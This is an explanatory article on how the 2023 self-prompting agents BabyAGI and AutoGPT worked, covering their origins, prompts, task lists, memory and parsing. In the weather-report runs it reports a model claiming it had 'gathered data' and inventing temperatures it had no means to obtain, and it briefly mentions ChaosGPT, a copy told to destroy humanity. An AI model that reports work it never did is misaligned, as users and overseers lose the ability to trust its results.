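# AutoGPT and BabyAGI: How Self-Prompting Agents Worked and Why They Are Hard to Trace

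## What were AutoGPT and BabyAGI?

AutoGPT and BabyAGI are two open-source programs from the spring of 2023 that let a language model pursue a goal by writing its own next instructions. A person typed in an objective, such as starting a company or researching a product, and the program called OpenAI's GPT-4 repeatedly, including some of the model's earlier output in each later request. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer in Edinburgh, wrote AutoGPT, and Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, made BabyAGI. BabyAGI kept a to-do list and used separate prompts to carry out, add and rank tasks, while AutoGPT had the model pick one command at a time from a list.

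People at the time called such programs "autonomous agents". A more exact term is *language model agent*, meaning a program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions specified in its output. The first public BabyAGI script barely fits this definition, because it could only respond to a task by having the model write text about it.

### The parts of a language model agent

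A *language model* takes in a piece of text, called the *prompt*, and continues it. Prompts and outputs both consist of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The *context window* is the maximum amount of text a model can take into account in one call. For the standard GPT-4 of March 2023, it was about 8,000 tokens, or about 6,000 English words. The model keeps nothing between calls, so an earlier result can affect a later answer only if other software copies it into the new prompt.

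Nor does a given prompt have one fixed continuation. For every possible next token *i* the model computes a score *z*ᵢ. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random, and the *sampling temperature* *T* sets how random the draw is:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring token is about 2.7 times as likely as the other at *T* = 1 and about 7.4 times as likely at *T* = 0.5. As *T* approaches zero, the model almost always picks the higher-scoring token over the other.

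The rest of the agent is ordinary code called the *scaffold*, which builds the prompts, runs commands and stores results. A *command*, or tool, is an operation the scaffold makes available, such as searching the web or saving a file. The model cannot search the web itself, so it outputs the command's name and the search terms, and the scaffold runs the search and pastes the results into a later prompt.

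Results soon outgrow the context window, so both projects offered a way to store them outside it. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. A *vector store* is a database that holds embeddings and returns the stored texts closest in meaning to a query. BabyAGI used a commercial vector store called Pinecone. Belcic and Stryker write in *What is BabyAGI?* that Pinecone records task results so that the program can retrieve them as context.

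*Self-prompting* means feeding a model's own output back to it as part of its next instructions, with no person writing them. In its smallest form:

1. The scaffold sends the prompt "Goal: plan a week of dinners. Name the first task."
2. The model outputs "List the vegetables now in season."
3. The scaffold sends the prompt "Goal: plan a week of dinners. Do this task: List the vegetables now in season."

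Someone using ChatGPT would have read the second line and decided what to type for the third. Here a few lines of code do this instead, and they would also have sent a foolish task forward.

### Precursors

Programmers had most of these components before GPT-4. In early 2022, researchers at Google described chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. This raised scores on arithmetic and other reasoning problems. Later that year, a group from Princeton and Google introduced ReAct, which alternated written reasoning with actions such as looking up a Wikipedia page, and fed each result back into the prompt. Other researchers trained models to call calculators and search engines. LangChain, an open-source library for linking prompts together, let hobbyists combine these techniques in an afternoon.

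"Agents aren't new," Nakajima told a 2023 conference in a talk available as Arize AI's *What Is BabyAGI?*. He thought BabyAGI was interesting "just because it never stopped", which is a fair account of what was new. A ReAct run ended when the model reached an answer, whereas each finished task in BabyAGI could lead to more tasks, and the program kept running until somebody shut it down.

### Nakajima's automated founder

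OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The next day a brand designer, Jackson Greathouse Fall, gave it the role of "HustleGPT, an entrepreneurial AI" and told it to turn $100 into as much money as legally possible. Fall promised to follow all its instructions, except those requiring manual labour, and to report the cash total. *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they're using it* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Fall set up a marketing site for eco-friendly products on the model's instructions, and that by 19 March he had more than 96,000 Twitter followers, up from under 4,000 a few weeks earlier. Imitators took up the "HustleGPT challenge" under its own hashtag.

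Nakajima wanted to join in but didn't have the time. In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*, he recalled noticing that the participants "were just doing what ChatGPT told them to do", and wondering whether he could remove the person altogether. He gave himself a weekend to prototype an autonomous startup founder. He based the design on his own working day, in which he starts at the top of a task list, adds tasks as work and emails come in, and occasionally reorders the list. He turned each of these three habits into a prompt and ran the prompts in a loop. When he asked the program to build a mobile health company, it produced text on the business model, fundraising, hiring and competitors.

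Nakajima gave a slightly different account to the journalist Mark Sullivan in Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*, saying that he had aimed to automate a venture capitalist's routine research. In both accounts, he began with a narrow purpose. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reports that only after sharing the prototype did he realise it would work better as a general task-doing agent than as a founder.

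On 28 and 29 March he presented the result in a Twitter thread as a "Task-driven Autonomous Agent". He had used about 50 prompts, and GPT-4 had generated the code, the thread and an accompanying "paper". The paper, *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*, has the abstract and numbered sections of a research article but no experiments, and a note at its head discloses that GPT-4 wrote it from the code. (In the podcast Nakajima guessed that the first prototype predated GPT-4. It can't have, if HustleGPT inspired it.)

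The name BabyAGI came from a friend of Nakajima's, who replied to the founder demo by asking whether he had just built a "baby AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can. When people asked for the code, Nakajima wanted a shorter name than "task-driven autonomous agent", so he used the friend's joke. The project's front page, *babyagi*, describes the script as "a pared-down version" of the agent of 28 March. *BabyAGI*, a post on noze's company blog, dates the release to 3 April. The version in the thread could search the web and add to files. Nakajima removed both features before publishing, which left 105 lines of code. He wanted to give other people a framework they could read in one sitting and build on.

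### The paperclip trial

Before the release, Nakajima had tried the prototype on other objectives, including making the world a better place and making as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip objective refers to a well-known AI safety thought experiment in which an AI with that single goal pursues it so effectively that it uses up every resource on Earth, including people. By Nakajima's account, the program's first output for this objective was that it was "actually kind of dangerous" and that the program should start by creating safety protocols. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a source of the thought experiment, shared the result and, as Nakajima remembers it, remarked that this was better than most big AI companies managed.

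This story is weak evidence about safety. The web is full of discussion of paperclips and AI, so a model trained on that text would plausibly produce text about safety when a prompt mentions both. It might have produced no warning for a goal without such a literature. The protocols were also only text on a to-do list, and no code made later tasks follow them.

The GPT-4-written paper devotes a section to the same thought experiment. It proposes a future "security and safety agent" to check the system's inputs and outputs against ethical guidelines, along with limits on the tasks the system may generate and continuous monitoring of its behaviour. The script that thousands of people copied in April had none of these safeguards. Its three prompts were for carrying out, creating and ranking tasks.

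### Richards and AutoGPT

Richards at first only wanted an agent that would email him the day's AI news. According to Sullivan's article, he told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that he ran into trouble because existing models struggled with "tasks that require long-term planning" and could not refine their approach from real-time feedback. He built AutoGPT to apply GPT-4 to longer, multi-step problems without constant human help.

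The first version was more about making money. Records collected by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, show that Richards created the repository on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4 came out, and that one of its earlier names was "entrepreneur-gpt". An early copy of the project's front page, *Auto-GPT*, describes a program that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth". Both makers were therefore thinking about an automated businessman in the same fortnight.

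The usual release date for AutoGPT is 30 March, when, according to Kahn, Richards uploaded it to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. But in the Arize talk, Nakajima recalled that AutoGPT was already under way before BabyAGI, had slowly gathered about 40 stars (public bookmarks by GitHub users), and "shot up" after his own paper appeared. If he is right, the code was public by 28 March at the latest, and interest in one project increased interest in the other. The repository's creation date is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, since a repository can stay private for weeks.

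### How the projects spread

Nakajima recalled that his demonstration video reached about a million views on Twitter. Within a week of releasing the script, he counted several dozen projects building on it, many by teams of two or three people he considered much better programmers than himself. The LangChain team published a version that could act on the internet.

AutoGPT grew even faster. *Agents on the Brain*, a commentary by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, records that it passed 100,000 GitHub stars on 21 April 2023, less than a month after launch, while BabyAGI had 12,000. Nakajima's explanation was that people quickly found BabyAGI couldn't do much and went looking for something more complete. Stars measure curiosity, though, since starring a project takes a second and doesn't require running it. *Fortune* and *Fast Company* both ran explainers in mid-April, and tabloids covered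 ChaosGPT, a copy of AutoGPT that someone had instructed to destroy humanity.

Coverage confused the two programs from the start. Kahn treated BabyAGI as one version of a general category called "AutoGPT". In *On AutoGPT*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz retracted an earlier statement that a venture capitalist with no coding background had created AutoGPT in a few days. A commenter on the post on the forum LessWrong pointed out the same mix-up and added that the diagram illustrating AutoGPT was BabyAGI's. That diagram, which shows separate agents for creating, ranking and executing tasks, is still used to illustrate AutoGPT, although Richards's program did not work that way.

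### What the makers claimed, and what others claimed for them

Nakajima claimed little for the BabyAGI script. In the Arize talk, he described users' disappointment that it couldn't do everything for them and answered, "It was not supposed to." The paper under his name made a bolder claim, that the system could perform "a wide range of tasks across diverse domains", but GPT-4 wrote that sentence from the code, and nobody had run tests to support it.

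Richards made large claims on AutoGPT's front page and then took some of them back. The program was designed to increase net worth, and the page promoted it as an early example of "GPT-4 running fully autonomously". According to the description Sullivan found on GitHub, AutoGPT also improved its own code. Further down, the early version of the page listed the program's limitations. It was an experiment and not a polished product, it was expensive to run, and it might do badly in complex business settings. "In fact, if it actually does, please share your results!" the page continued, apparently meaning if it did well.

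Other people were less careful. Kahn wrote that BabyAGI could plan and automatically run a campaign to grow a Twitter following, then explained several paragraphs later that Nakajima's original did not execute its responses and that only other developers' versions acted on the internet. Sullivan presented agents as a possible step toward artificial general intelligence. On LessWrong, *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023) argued that self-prompting would imitate some of the advantages of human thought. It also took the fact that BabyAGI had been built in about three days as a sign that improvements would come easily. Someone on the same page who had spent a few days with both programs was surprised at how hard it was to get useful multistep work out of them.

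The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, whom Kahn interviewed, thought the most immediate risk was a large accidental bill from OpenAI. He could also easily imagine scenarios in which such agents "would be difficult to control", and wanted their development assessed carefully.

### Afterwards

Nakajima explored turning BabyAGI into a company but did not want to run one alongside his fund, so he kept it as a hobby and released modified versions under animal names. The original script was archived in September 2024, according to the project note in Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI*. By contrast, Richards's company, Significant Gravitas, raised $12 million in venture funding in October 2023, and AutoGPT's *Toran Bruce Richards* now describes its product as a platform on which anyone can build and run agents. Trendshift's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* (2026) shows 188,200 stars for the repository in late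 November 2026, but most date from the program's first months, when it was quite different software. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from its programming interface on 23 October 2026, so nobody can now rerun either original through it on the model its maker used.

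## How did BabyAGI create, rank and carry out tasks?

BabyAGI kept a *task list*, a queue of short task descriptions that the language model rewrote on every cycle. The user supplied an objective and a first task. The scaffold then took the task at the front of the list and prompted the model to respond to it, suggest further tasks based on that response, and rank all the waiting tasks. It then repeated the cycle with the new first task.

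Other programmers copied and rewrote the script, so its workings are easy to follow. waynejo's *babyagi_scala* translates what looks like the earliest version into Scala. A Chinese-language walkthrough, *BabyAGI源码解读(2)*, reprints a later and longer version of Nakajima's own Python code. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* rebuilds the design with LangChain's library and prints the output of a short run. These versions differ in places, and some of the differences affected what information the model received.

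### One cycle

The project's front page, *babyagi*, describes an infinite loop of four steps. With the last step split in two, a cycle goes like this:

1. Take the first task off the task list.
2. Send it to the model along with the objective, and keep the reply as the task's result.
3. Save the result in the vector store.
4. Send the result to the model, ask for new tasks, and add them to the end of the list.
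5. Send the names of all waiting tasks to the model, ask for them back in order of priority, and replace the old list with the reply.

Each cycle therefore calls the model three times, to carry out a task, create tasks and rank them. Nakajima named the functions that make these calls the execution agent, the task creation agent and the prioritization agent, which is why diagrams of BabyAGI show three agents passing work to one another. In the code, the agents are three prompts, and LangChain passes the same model to all of them. The ranking prompt contains the phrase "the ultimate objective of your team", but the agents share only the text that the scaffold copies from one prompt into the next.

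Nakajima wrote all three prompts "zero shot", as he put it in the talk published by Arize AI, meaning they contain no worked examples. The model therefore had to infer what a good task looked like.

### Carrying out a task

In the early script, *babyagi*, the execution prompt describes the model as an AI that performs one task towards an objective. It then gives the objective, a list of previously completed tasks and the current task, and ends with "Response:" for the model to continue from. The script treats the model's reply as the result without parsing it, even if the reply only describes work that was never done.

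The previously completed tasks come from the vector store. The scaffold computes an embedding of the objective and looks for the five stored results closest to it in meaning. LangChain's version then adds only the names of the tasks that produced those results to the prompt, not the text of the results. If an earlier task was "Find three suppliers", a later execution prompt can include those words without naming a single supplier. The version that LangChain later packaged in its library also retrieved only the names.

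The search also uses the same query every time, because the objective never changes during a run. A task about packaging and a task about tax law get the same five names, unless some newer result happens to resemble the objective more closely than one of the five did. (LangChain made this slightly worse by accident. It replaced Pinecone with FAISS, a free vector store that runs on the user's own computer, and set it up to score matches by distance, so that a high score means a poor match. The code still sorts from high to low, which puts the least relevant of the five names first.)

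The earliest script may have made no use of its memory. In waynejo's translation, the scaffold fetches five task names but leaves them out of the execution prompt. They appear only in a debugging line that is switched off. The project's front page, *babyagi*, likewise describes an execution prompt made up of the role, the objective and the task. If the translation is faithful, the first release saved every result to Pinecone and searched it on every cycle, but none of this affected what the model wrote. The line about completed tasks was presumably added to fix this.

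### Creating new tasks

The creation prompt contains the objective, the latest result, the task that produced it and the names of the tasks still waiting. It is the only later prompt that includes a result's text, at least in LangChain's version. Nakajima asked for new tasks that "do not overlap with incomplete tasks" and told the model to return them "as an array", a list in programming notation such as ["Find suppliers", "Compare prices"].

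However, the scaffold can't parse arrays. Both LangChain and waynejo split the reply at its line breaks and treat each line as a task. An array written on one line would become a single task with brackets and quotation marks in its name. An introductory line such as "Here are the new tasks:" would also become a task, and so would "No new tasks are needed", so the model had no good way to indicate that there was nothing to add. Replies like these are probably why the ranking prompt includes an instruction to clean up the tasks' formatting as well as reorder them.

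Repetition was a known weakness of BabyAGI. Nakajima told Arize AI that it retrieved relevant past tasks when creating new ones, to reduce repetition, but admitted that the problem was "absolutely not solved". In the code, BabyAGI puts the retrieved task names in the execution prompt, if it uses them at all. The creation prompt mentions only the latest finished task, so the model could easily propose a task it had already done three cycles earlier.

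The later script reprinted in *BabyAGI源码解读(2)* fixes some of this. It tells the model to write a numbered list with one task per line, or a set sentence if there is nothing to add. The parser discards that sentence correctly, but it also strips all punctuation from task names to tidy them. "Find suppliers charging under $1.50" would go onto the list as "Find suppliers charging under 150", and every later prompt would contain the wrong price.

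### Ranking the list

To rank the waiting tasks, the scaffold sends the model their names, the objective and the number at which the new list should start. The early prompt doesn't define priority, but under the later one the model should put first the tasks that are prerequisites for others or "more essential for meeting the objective".

Nakajima told Arize AI that this call began as "a deduping agent", because he had seen the program create duplicate tasks. Since the model was going to rewrite the list anyway, he thought it might as well reorder it too. But the prompt he published includes the instruction "Do not remove any tasks", which rules out removing duplicates. Only the creation prompt was meant to prevent them.

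Tasks could still disappear. LangChain's parser splits each line of the reply at the first full stop, taking the text before it as the task's number and the text after it as the task's name. The scaffold silently drops any line without a full stop, so "4. Compare prices" is kept, but "4) Compare prices" and "- Compare prices" are permanently lost. waynejo's parser is stricter. It splits at every full stop and accepts only lines with exactly two parts, so it also loses "4. Find prices in U.S. dollars", which splits into four. The model might also leave a task out, and none of these programs compares the new list with the old one. In the later script, an empty or wholly unreadable reply leaves the old list in place, but a partly readable reply still replaces it.

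Text that isn't a task can also end up in the task list. If the model began its reply with "Sure. Here is the list", LangChain's parser would record a task called "Here is the list" with the number "Sure". If that task reached the front of the list, the scaffold would send it to the model, then crash trying to convert "Sure" to an integer before printing or saving the result.

LangChain's scaffold gives each new task a number but includes only the task names in the ranking prompt. The model therefore renumbers the whole list on each cycle, so a task's number is a poor guide to its history. The list also doesn't record which result led to which task, which makes a finished run harder to trace.

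### How the task list grows

Each cycle removes one task and adds however many the model creates. If *p* tasks are waiting at the start of a cycle and the model creates *c* new ones, then, as long as none get lost in the ranking, the number waiting afterwards is

*p*′ = *p* − 1 + *c*

If the list starts with one task and the model creates *c* new tasks in every cycle, the list has 1 + *n*(*c* − 1) tasks after *n* cycles. With five new tasks per cycle, it has 41 tasks after ten cycles and 401 after a hundred. If the model creates exactly one task each time, the list stays at one task and the program still never finishes. The list runs out only if the model creates fewer than one task per cycle on average, but the early version of BabyAGI prompted it for "new tasks", in the plural, every time.

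BabyAGI completes exactly one task per cycle, so tasks are generated faster than they are completed whenever the model creates more than one in a cycle. *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*, the paper that GPT-4 wrote about the prototype, treats this as only a possibility, listing overload as a risk "if the task generation rate exceeds the completion rate".

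A longer list also costs more, because the creation and ranking prompts both include every waiting task and the ranking reply has to repeat them all. If the list grows by a steady amount each cycle, the total text the user pays for grows roughly with the square of the number of cycles. Nakajima warned on the front page of *babyagi* that running the script continuously could lead to high usage of OpenAI's paid service.

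Caps on reply length roughly limited how far the task list could grow. waynejo's translation, which calls an older OpenAI model than GPT-4, caps the creation reply at 100 tokens and the ranking reply at 1,000. If a task takes about 20 tokens, the creation call can return about five, and the last may break off mid-phrase. The ranking reply has room for about 50 tasks, and at that rate the list would reach this length after about a dozen cycles. After that, the reply would be cut off before the end of the list, and the lowest-ranked tasks would be lost. The later script allows 2,000 tokens for each reply.

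None of these versions tests whether the objective has been met, either in code or by prompting the model. LangChain's loop stops only when it reaches a maximum number of cycles set by the user. Without that limit, according to a comment in the code, it "will keep on going forever", and it would continue even with an empty task list. The later script in *BabyAGI源码解读(2)* and waynejo's script both print "Done." and exit once the list is empty. That is an improvement, but an empty list only means that the model has stopped proposing tasks or the parser has lost them, which could happen well before the objective is met or long after.

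### A weather report for San Francisco

LangChain published a small run that shows most of this process. The objective was "Write a weather report for SF today" and the first task was "Make a todo list". LangChain set the sampling temperature to zero and capped the run at three cycles. The language model carried out the tasks alone, with no access to weather data.

| Cycle | Tasks waiting at the start | Task carried out | Result |
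|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Make a todo list | A list of four steps, ending with publication |
| 2 | 5 | Gather data on the expected temperature range | A low of 55°F and a high of 68°F |
| 3 | 9 | Check the current weather conditions | About 65°F now, with a range of 60–70°F for the day |

In the second cycle the model wrote that it had "gathered data", which it had no means of doing. In the third it gave a different temperature range for the same city on the same day. Random sampling is an unlikely explanation, because the sampling temperature was zero. The more likely cause is how the scaffold handles results. The execution prompt for the third cycle could include the name of the finished temperature task but not the figures 55 and 68, so the model had no range to copy and made up another.

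LangChain was open about this. Its guide introduces BabyAGI as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks".

The invented forecast affected the task list because the next task-creation prompt included it. The model then added five tasks, including calculating the day's average temperature and comparing the expected range with the historical average. An error in one cycle can therefore shape the tasks in later cycles and compound. Another new task was to find the probability of precipitation, although "Collect data on the expected precipitation for the day" was already on the list and the prompt had asked for no overlap.

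The ranking call reordered the remaining tasks. "Check the current weather conditions in SF" had been task 5, behind the task of analysing the data and creating the report, and became task 3. The precipitation task moved from 3 to 9. The new order was better, since checking the weather should come before writing about it. But a note about "task 3" made after the first cycle would have referred to a different task one cycle later.

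The cap then ended the run, after the scaffold had created and ranked another list of tasks that it never printed. Writing the report was still on the list of nine tasks, where the model had numbered it tenth, although the third result could loosely count as a report.

### The same objective with a search engine

LangChain's *BabyAGI with Tools* describes the executor in that run as "just an LLM which made stuff up" and replaces it. The new executor could search the web and call a separate prompt that wrote to-do lists. Search results from the new run date it to 9 April 2023, and the weather information it used was real rather than made up.

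While working on the task "Make a todo list", the model searched for the current weather and found a high of 67°F with a west-north-westerly wind. It then called the to-do prompt, which returned nine steps, and gave a final answer that summarised the steps but left out the weather. The scaffold saves only the final answer, so the weather data was lost. The model repeated the exact same search in the second cycle and searched for the current weather again in the third.

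The second cycle's result gave the temperature in San Francisco as 67°F (strictly, the day's high), along with the wind speed and a clear to partly cloudy sky. A person would have stopped at this short weather report, but the creation call added ten more tasks. Seven of them began "Include any relevant data from" and differed only in the source, such as nearby cities, local meteorologists or satellite images. The list had gone from 1 task to 9 and then to 18, so it grew faster with a better executor than it had before. This compares only two short runs, and the longer to-do list in the first cycle probably contributed a lot to the faster growth. Still, accurate results were not enough to make the program stop.

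The model also misnumbered the nine tasks. It numbered the first eight from 2 to 9 and the last, "Research current weather conditions in San Francisco", as 1. This caused no harm because the next ranking moved that task to the front as task 3. If it had reached the front as task 1, its result would have had the same storage label as the run's first result. In waynejo's Pinecone version, saving under an existing label overwrites the earlier entry.

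LangChain also published a JavaScript version, with a limit of ten cycles and a similar objective. In the run shown in LangChain's *baby agi*, the task "Make a todo list" produced a weather report (sunny and 70°F with light winds) instead of a list. Every execution prompt includes the objective next to the task, and here the model seems to have answered the objective. The scaffold could not detect that the first reply had already done what the user asked.

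### Nakajima's later versions

Nakajima improved BabyAGI by watching it work. He told Cognitive Revolution that when BabyAGI did something differently than he would have, he thought about what to adjust to make it act more like him. The resulting variants had animal names in alphabetical order.

BabyBeeAGI combined several functions in a single, more complex task management prompt. E2B's *Task management & functionality BabyAGI expansion*, an entry in a directory of AI agents, describes it as better at analysing and combining information but slower, with occasional errors. BabyBeeAGI doesn't seem to have solved the stopping problem. According to There's AI For That's *What is BabyBeeAGI?*, another directory entry and not a strong source, the program ran until somebody turned it off.

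BabyCatAGI made the bigger change. E2B reports that it created tasks only once, then worked through the list. In terms of the formula above, *c* is zero after the initial plan, so a plan of eight tasks ends after eight executions. Tasks could also depend on earlier ones, and the scaffold used these dependencies to pull in the relevant results, where the original had supplied at most a list of names. At the end, it combined the results into a summary report. The program was about 300 lines of code. It was less flexible than BabyAGI because it could no longer add tasks based on what it discovered along the way, which was the feature that had made BabyAGI famous.

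A later variant, BabyFoxAGI, restored some adaptation between runs. It saved a reflection at the end of each run and retrieved the most relevant past reflection when planning a new one. E2B's *Mod of BabyAGI with a new parallel UI panel* reports that this slowly led to better task lists.

By September 2024, when Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI, he had moved away from task lists as the core of the design. On the new *babyagi* page, he wrote that trying to expand BabyAGI had convinced him that the best route to a general agent was "to build the simplest thing that can build itself". The replacement stores functions, which are small pieces of code, in a database and lets a model write new ones. Its documentation, copied by Ecosyste.ms, describes a log of every function call with its inputs, outputs, running time and errors, and a record of which functions depend on which. One experimental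 feature still has the model generate its own tasks, by producing requests that a certain kind of user might make. The person running it sets the number of tasks in advance. Nakajima's example uses a salesperson at a software company and three tasks.

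## How did AutoGPT choose its next action?

AutoGPT chose its actions one at a time. On each cycle, the scaffold sent the model a long prompt containing the user's goals and a list of commands, and the model replied with written reasoning and the name of one command. The scaffold ran that command, added the result to its record of the run, and prompted the model again. AutoGPT had no task list like BabyAGI's, so the model's plans for later steps existed only as text in its earlier replies.

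### The prompt

A blog note, *AutoGPT's Prompt*, reproduces the prompt that the program sent to OpenAI on 18 April 2023 with its default name and goals. It begins "You are Entrepreneur-GPT" and describes an AI that develops and runs businesses. The next instruction is to make decisions without the user's help and to prefer simple strategies "with no legal complications". The three goals that follow are to increase net worth, grow a Twitter account, and develop and manage several businesses.

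Users could enter a name, a role and up to five goals for the agent when the program started. The rest of the prompt was the same for everyone and began with four constraints. One included a "~4000 word limit for short term memory" and an instruction to save important information to files immediately. The code actually left room for only about 3,000 tokens, or roughly 2,250 English words. Another constraint was "No user assistance", although by default the program waited for the user to approve each command.

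The prompt then listed nineteen numbered commands and the arguments each needed. The model could use them to search Google, search a web page for the answer to a question, manage files, generate images, run Python files and start helper agents. It could also choose "do_nothing", or "task_complete", which shut the program down. No command posted to Twitter, although growing a Twitter account was a default goal, so the model would have had to write and run its own script for that. The list included shell commands, which control the user's computer directly, even when the user had not enabled them. If the model then tried one, the scaffold replied with a refusal that ended "Do not attempt to bypass the restriction."

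The prompt has a short list of resources, such as internet access and long-term memory, followed by a section headed "Performance Evaluation". That section contains instructions to review past actions, self-criticize constructively and finish in as few steps as possible, because "every command has a cost". The scaffold didn't score the model on any of this.

Finally, the prompt required the reply to be in *JSON*, a text format that puts labelled fields inside curly brackets so that ordinary code can read them. A "thoughts" section had fields for the main thought, the reasoning, a plan, self-criticism and a summary to speak aloud to the user. A "command" section held exactly one command, such as {"name": "google", "args": {"input": "vegan chocolate recipes"}}.

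### Fitting the past into the prompt

These instructions stayed the same throughout a run. A Japanese walkthrough of the code, *[2023年4月版]Auto-GPTのコードを解き明かす。驚異のAIハック!* (2023), identifies the key to the design as combining this fixed prompt with a growing history and relying on the model to adjust its answers. AutoGPT was self-prompting in that later prompts included the model's earlier thoughts and plans. BabyAGI went further by using a task written by the model as the instruction itself.

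A copy of the file that assembled each prompt, *AutoGPT / autogpt /chat.py*, shows how the scaffold selected from that history:

1. Start with the fixed prompt and add the date and time.
2. Search the stored memories for up to ten past events, using the last nine messages as the query, and add them under the words "This reminds you of these events from your past".
3. If the total is over 2,500 tokens, drop retrieved events from the end of the list until it isn't.
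4. Set aside room for the user's next message.
5. Add messages from the history, newest first, and stop at the first one that would take the total over 3,000 tokens.
6. Put the user's message at the end.

The default limit for a call was 4,000 tokens, and the scaffold kept 1,000 of these for the reply. If the fixed text takes *f* tokens, the retrieved events *m* and the user's message *u*, the space left for recent history is

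*h* = 3,000 − *f* − *m* − *u*, where *f* + *m* ≤ 2,500

The default prompt comes to roughly 1,000 tokens, so early in a run there was room for nearly 2,000 tokens of history. Later on, retrieved events could take up 1,500 tokens and leave fewer than 500 for history, which is enough for one or two replies. A long result made this worse. If the newest message didn't fit, the scaffold stopped there and included no recent history at all, not even the short messages before it. (Very long goals could freeze the program. If the fixed text alone exceeded 2,500 tokens, the scaffold would go on trying to drop memories it didn't have.)

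The memory search probably also returned much of what the history already contained. Each stored event consisted of one of the model's replies, the command's result and the user's message. The query was the text of the latest replies and results, so the closest matches would usually be the events that had just happened. To retrieve an older event, the model first had to write about something similar, which changed the next query. This helps make sense of the otherwise odd constraint in the prompt that "thinking about similar events" will help the model remember.

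When a user approved a command by typing "y", the scaffold sent "GENERATE NEXT COMMAND JSON" as the user's message. It then saved those words to memory under the label "Human Feedback", although no human had written them.

The same file shows that in mid-April the main call used the program's "fast" model, which was GPT-3.5 unless the user changed the setting. By default, then, the weaker model chose the commands, although the project's front page, *Auto-GPT*, described the program as "driven by GPT-4". A programmer's note beside the line marks it as something to fix.

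### From reply to command

The scaffold could act only on a reply that it could read as JSON, and models often added a stray sentence or left out a bracket. According to the code in the Japanese walkthrough, AutoGPT tried increasingly desperate repairs:

1. Remove any tab characters and try to read the reply.
2. Apply a set of automatic corrections and try again.
3. Discard everything before the first curly bracket and after the last one, then try again.
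4. Send the text to the fast model along with the expected format, and ask for a corrected version.
5. If that fails too, hand back the original text and log the message "Failed to fix AI output, telling the AI."

For the fourth step, the prompt began "You are now the following python function" and described a function that was "brilliant at guessing when the format is incorrect". No code for this function existed, so the model had to generate its return value, with the sampling temperature set to zero.

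The scaffold ran this procedure twice for every reply, first to show the thoughts on the screen and then to extract the command. If a reply was badly broken, the two calls to the model could in principle return different repairs, so the user would read the thoughts from one repair while the program ran the command from the other. The memory store kept only the original, unrepaired reply.

When every repair failed, the scaffold was supposed to give the model an error message that would help it correct its output. Some of these messages didn't help. If the unreadable text contained the word "command" anywhere, the code tried to look up a "command" field in what was still a plain string, and Python returned the error "string indices must be integers". This accurately described the failed lookup, but it didn't identify the mistake in the model's output, such as a missing bracket.

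The scaffold compared the command's name with those in a long chain of conditions. If the model had invented a command, the scaffold returned "Unknown command" and a reminder to use the listed commands. A real command with a missing argument also produced an error. For example, a Google search without search terms would return just "Error: 'input'". In each case, the scaffold used the error text as the command's result and continued the loop. This made the program hard to crash, but it left recovery entirely to the model, and no code stopped the model from repeating the same mistake.

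The loop ended when the model chose the "task_complete" command. The command took a reason as its argument, but the scaffold shut down without examining the reason or checking whether the goals had been met. BabyAGI's prompts, by contrast, gave the model no way to declare the objective complete.

LangChain rewrote AutoGPT for its own library, with nearly all of the loop in a single function. The code has a comment about stopping at a limit and a counter that goes up on every cycle, but it never checks the counter. Users who had turned on human feedback were meant to be able to end a run by typing "q" or "stop", but the code adds a line break in front of their input before comparing it with those words, so neither would have worked.

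### A cycle in practice

*Explain Auto GPT* prints part of a run on version 0.2.1. The user had named the agent GPT, described it as "an AI designed to search and analyse information" and given it one goal, to search for news about GPT-4. The model had already run a Google search. With the search results in its prompt, it filled in the reply as follows:

| Field | Content, in summary |
|---|---|
| Thought | Saving the search results to a file would be useful |
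| Reasoning | An AI with a short-term memory should save important information, and a file would avoid a repeat search |
| Plan | Use the file-writing command, choose a descriptive file name, consider a timestamp |
| Criticism | Keep the information easy to find and avoid unnecessary files |
| Speech | The results will go into a file |
| Command | Write eight links to "gpt4_news.txt" |

The reasoning closely follows the constraint about short-term memory, so the fixed prompt plausibly had a large influence on this choice. It is less clear whether text of this kind explains a model's choice. The format called for a "long-term plan", but the plan covers only the command the model was about to issue, and the command doesn't quite match the plan because the file name has no timestamp.

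The file would have listed the names and web addresses of eight sources, but not what the articles reported. The run also may not have needed another step. Its only goal was to search for news, and the model had done that, so it could have issued "task_complete" instead.

### Helper agents

The model could also pass work to other agents, which the fixed prompt described as "GPT-3.5 powered Agents for delegation of simple tasks". It started an agent with the "start_agent" command, for which it wrote a name, a short task description and a prompt. Other commands let it message an agent, list the current agents or delete one.

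None of the three arguments gives a helper any commands to run, so a helper was probably just a separate conversation with GPT-3.5 that returned text. It could still condense a long passage, for instance, so that only its answer took up space in the main prompt. Using a helper was also the most literal form of self-prompting, because one model call wrote the complete instructions for another.

Helpers had no fixed jobs. The main model might start a helper to draft a slogan in one run and start none in another. Even when it had started several helpers, it chose each command by itself.

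### A plan without a task list

The code does very little with the plan. The function that extracts the command reads only the "command" section of the reply. Another function splits the plan into lines and prints them on the screen in green. After that, the plan remains only in the stored reply, which may not fit into the next prompt.

In the next cycle, the model wrote a new plan, which could continue the old one, reorder it or drop parts of it. No code compared the two plans or checked that the command followed from either. LangChain's version of AutoGPT has variables for a name, a memory store, a message history and a set of tools, among others, but none for tasks. In BabyAGI, by contrast, a task stayed on the list until the program carried it out or the ranking step lost it.

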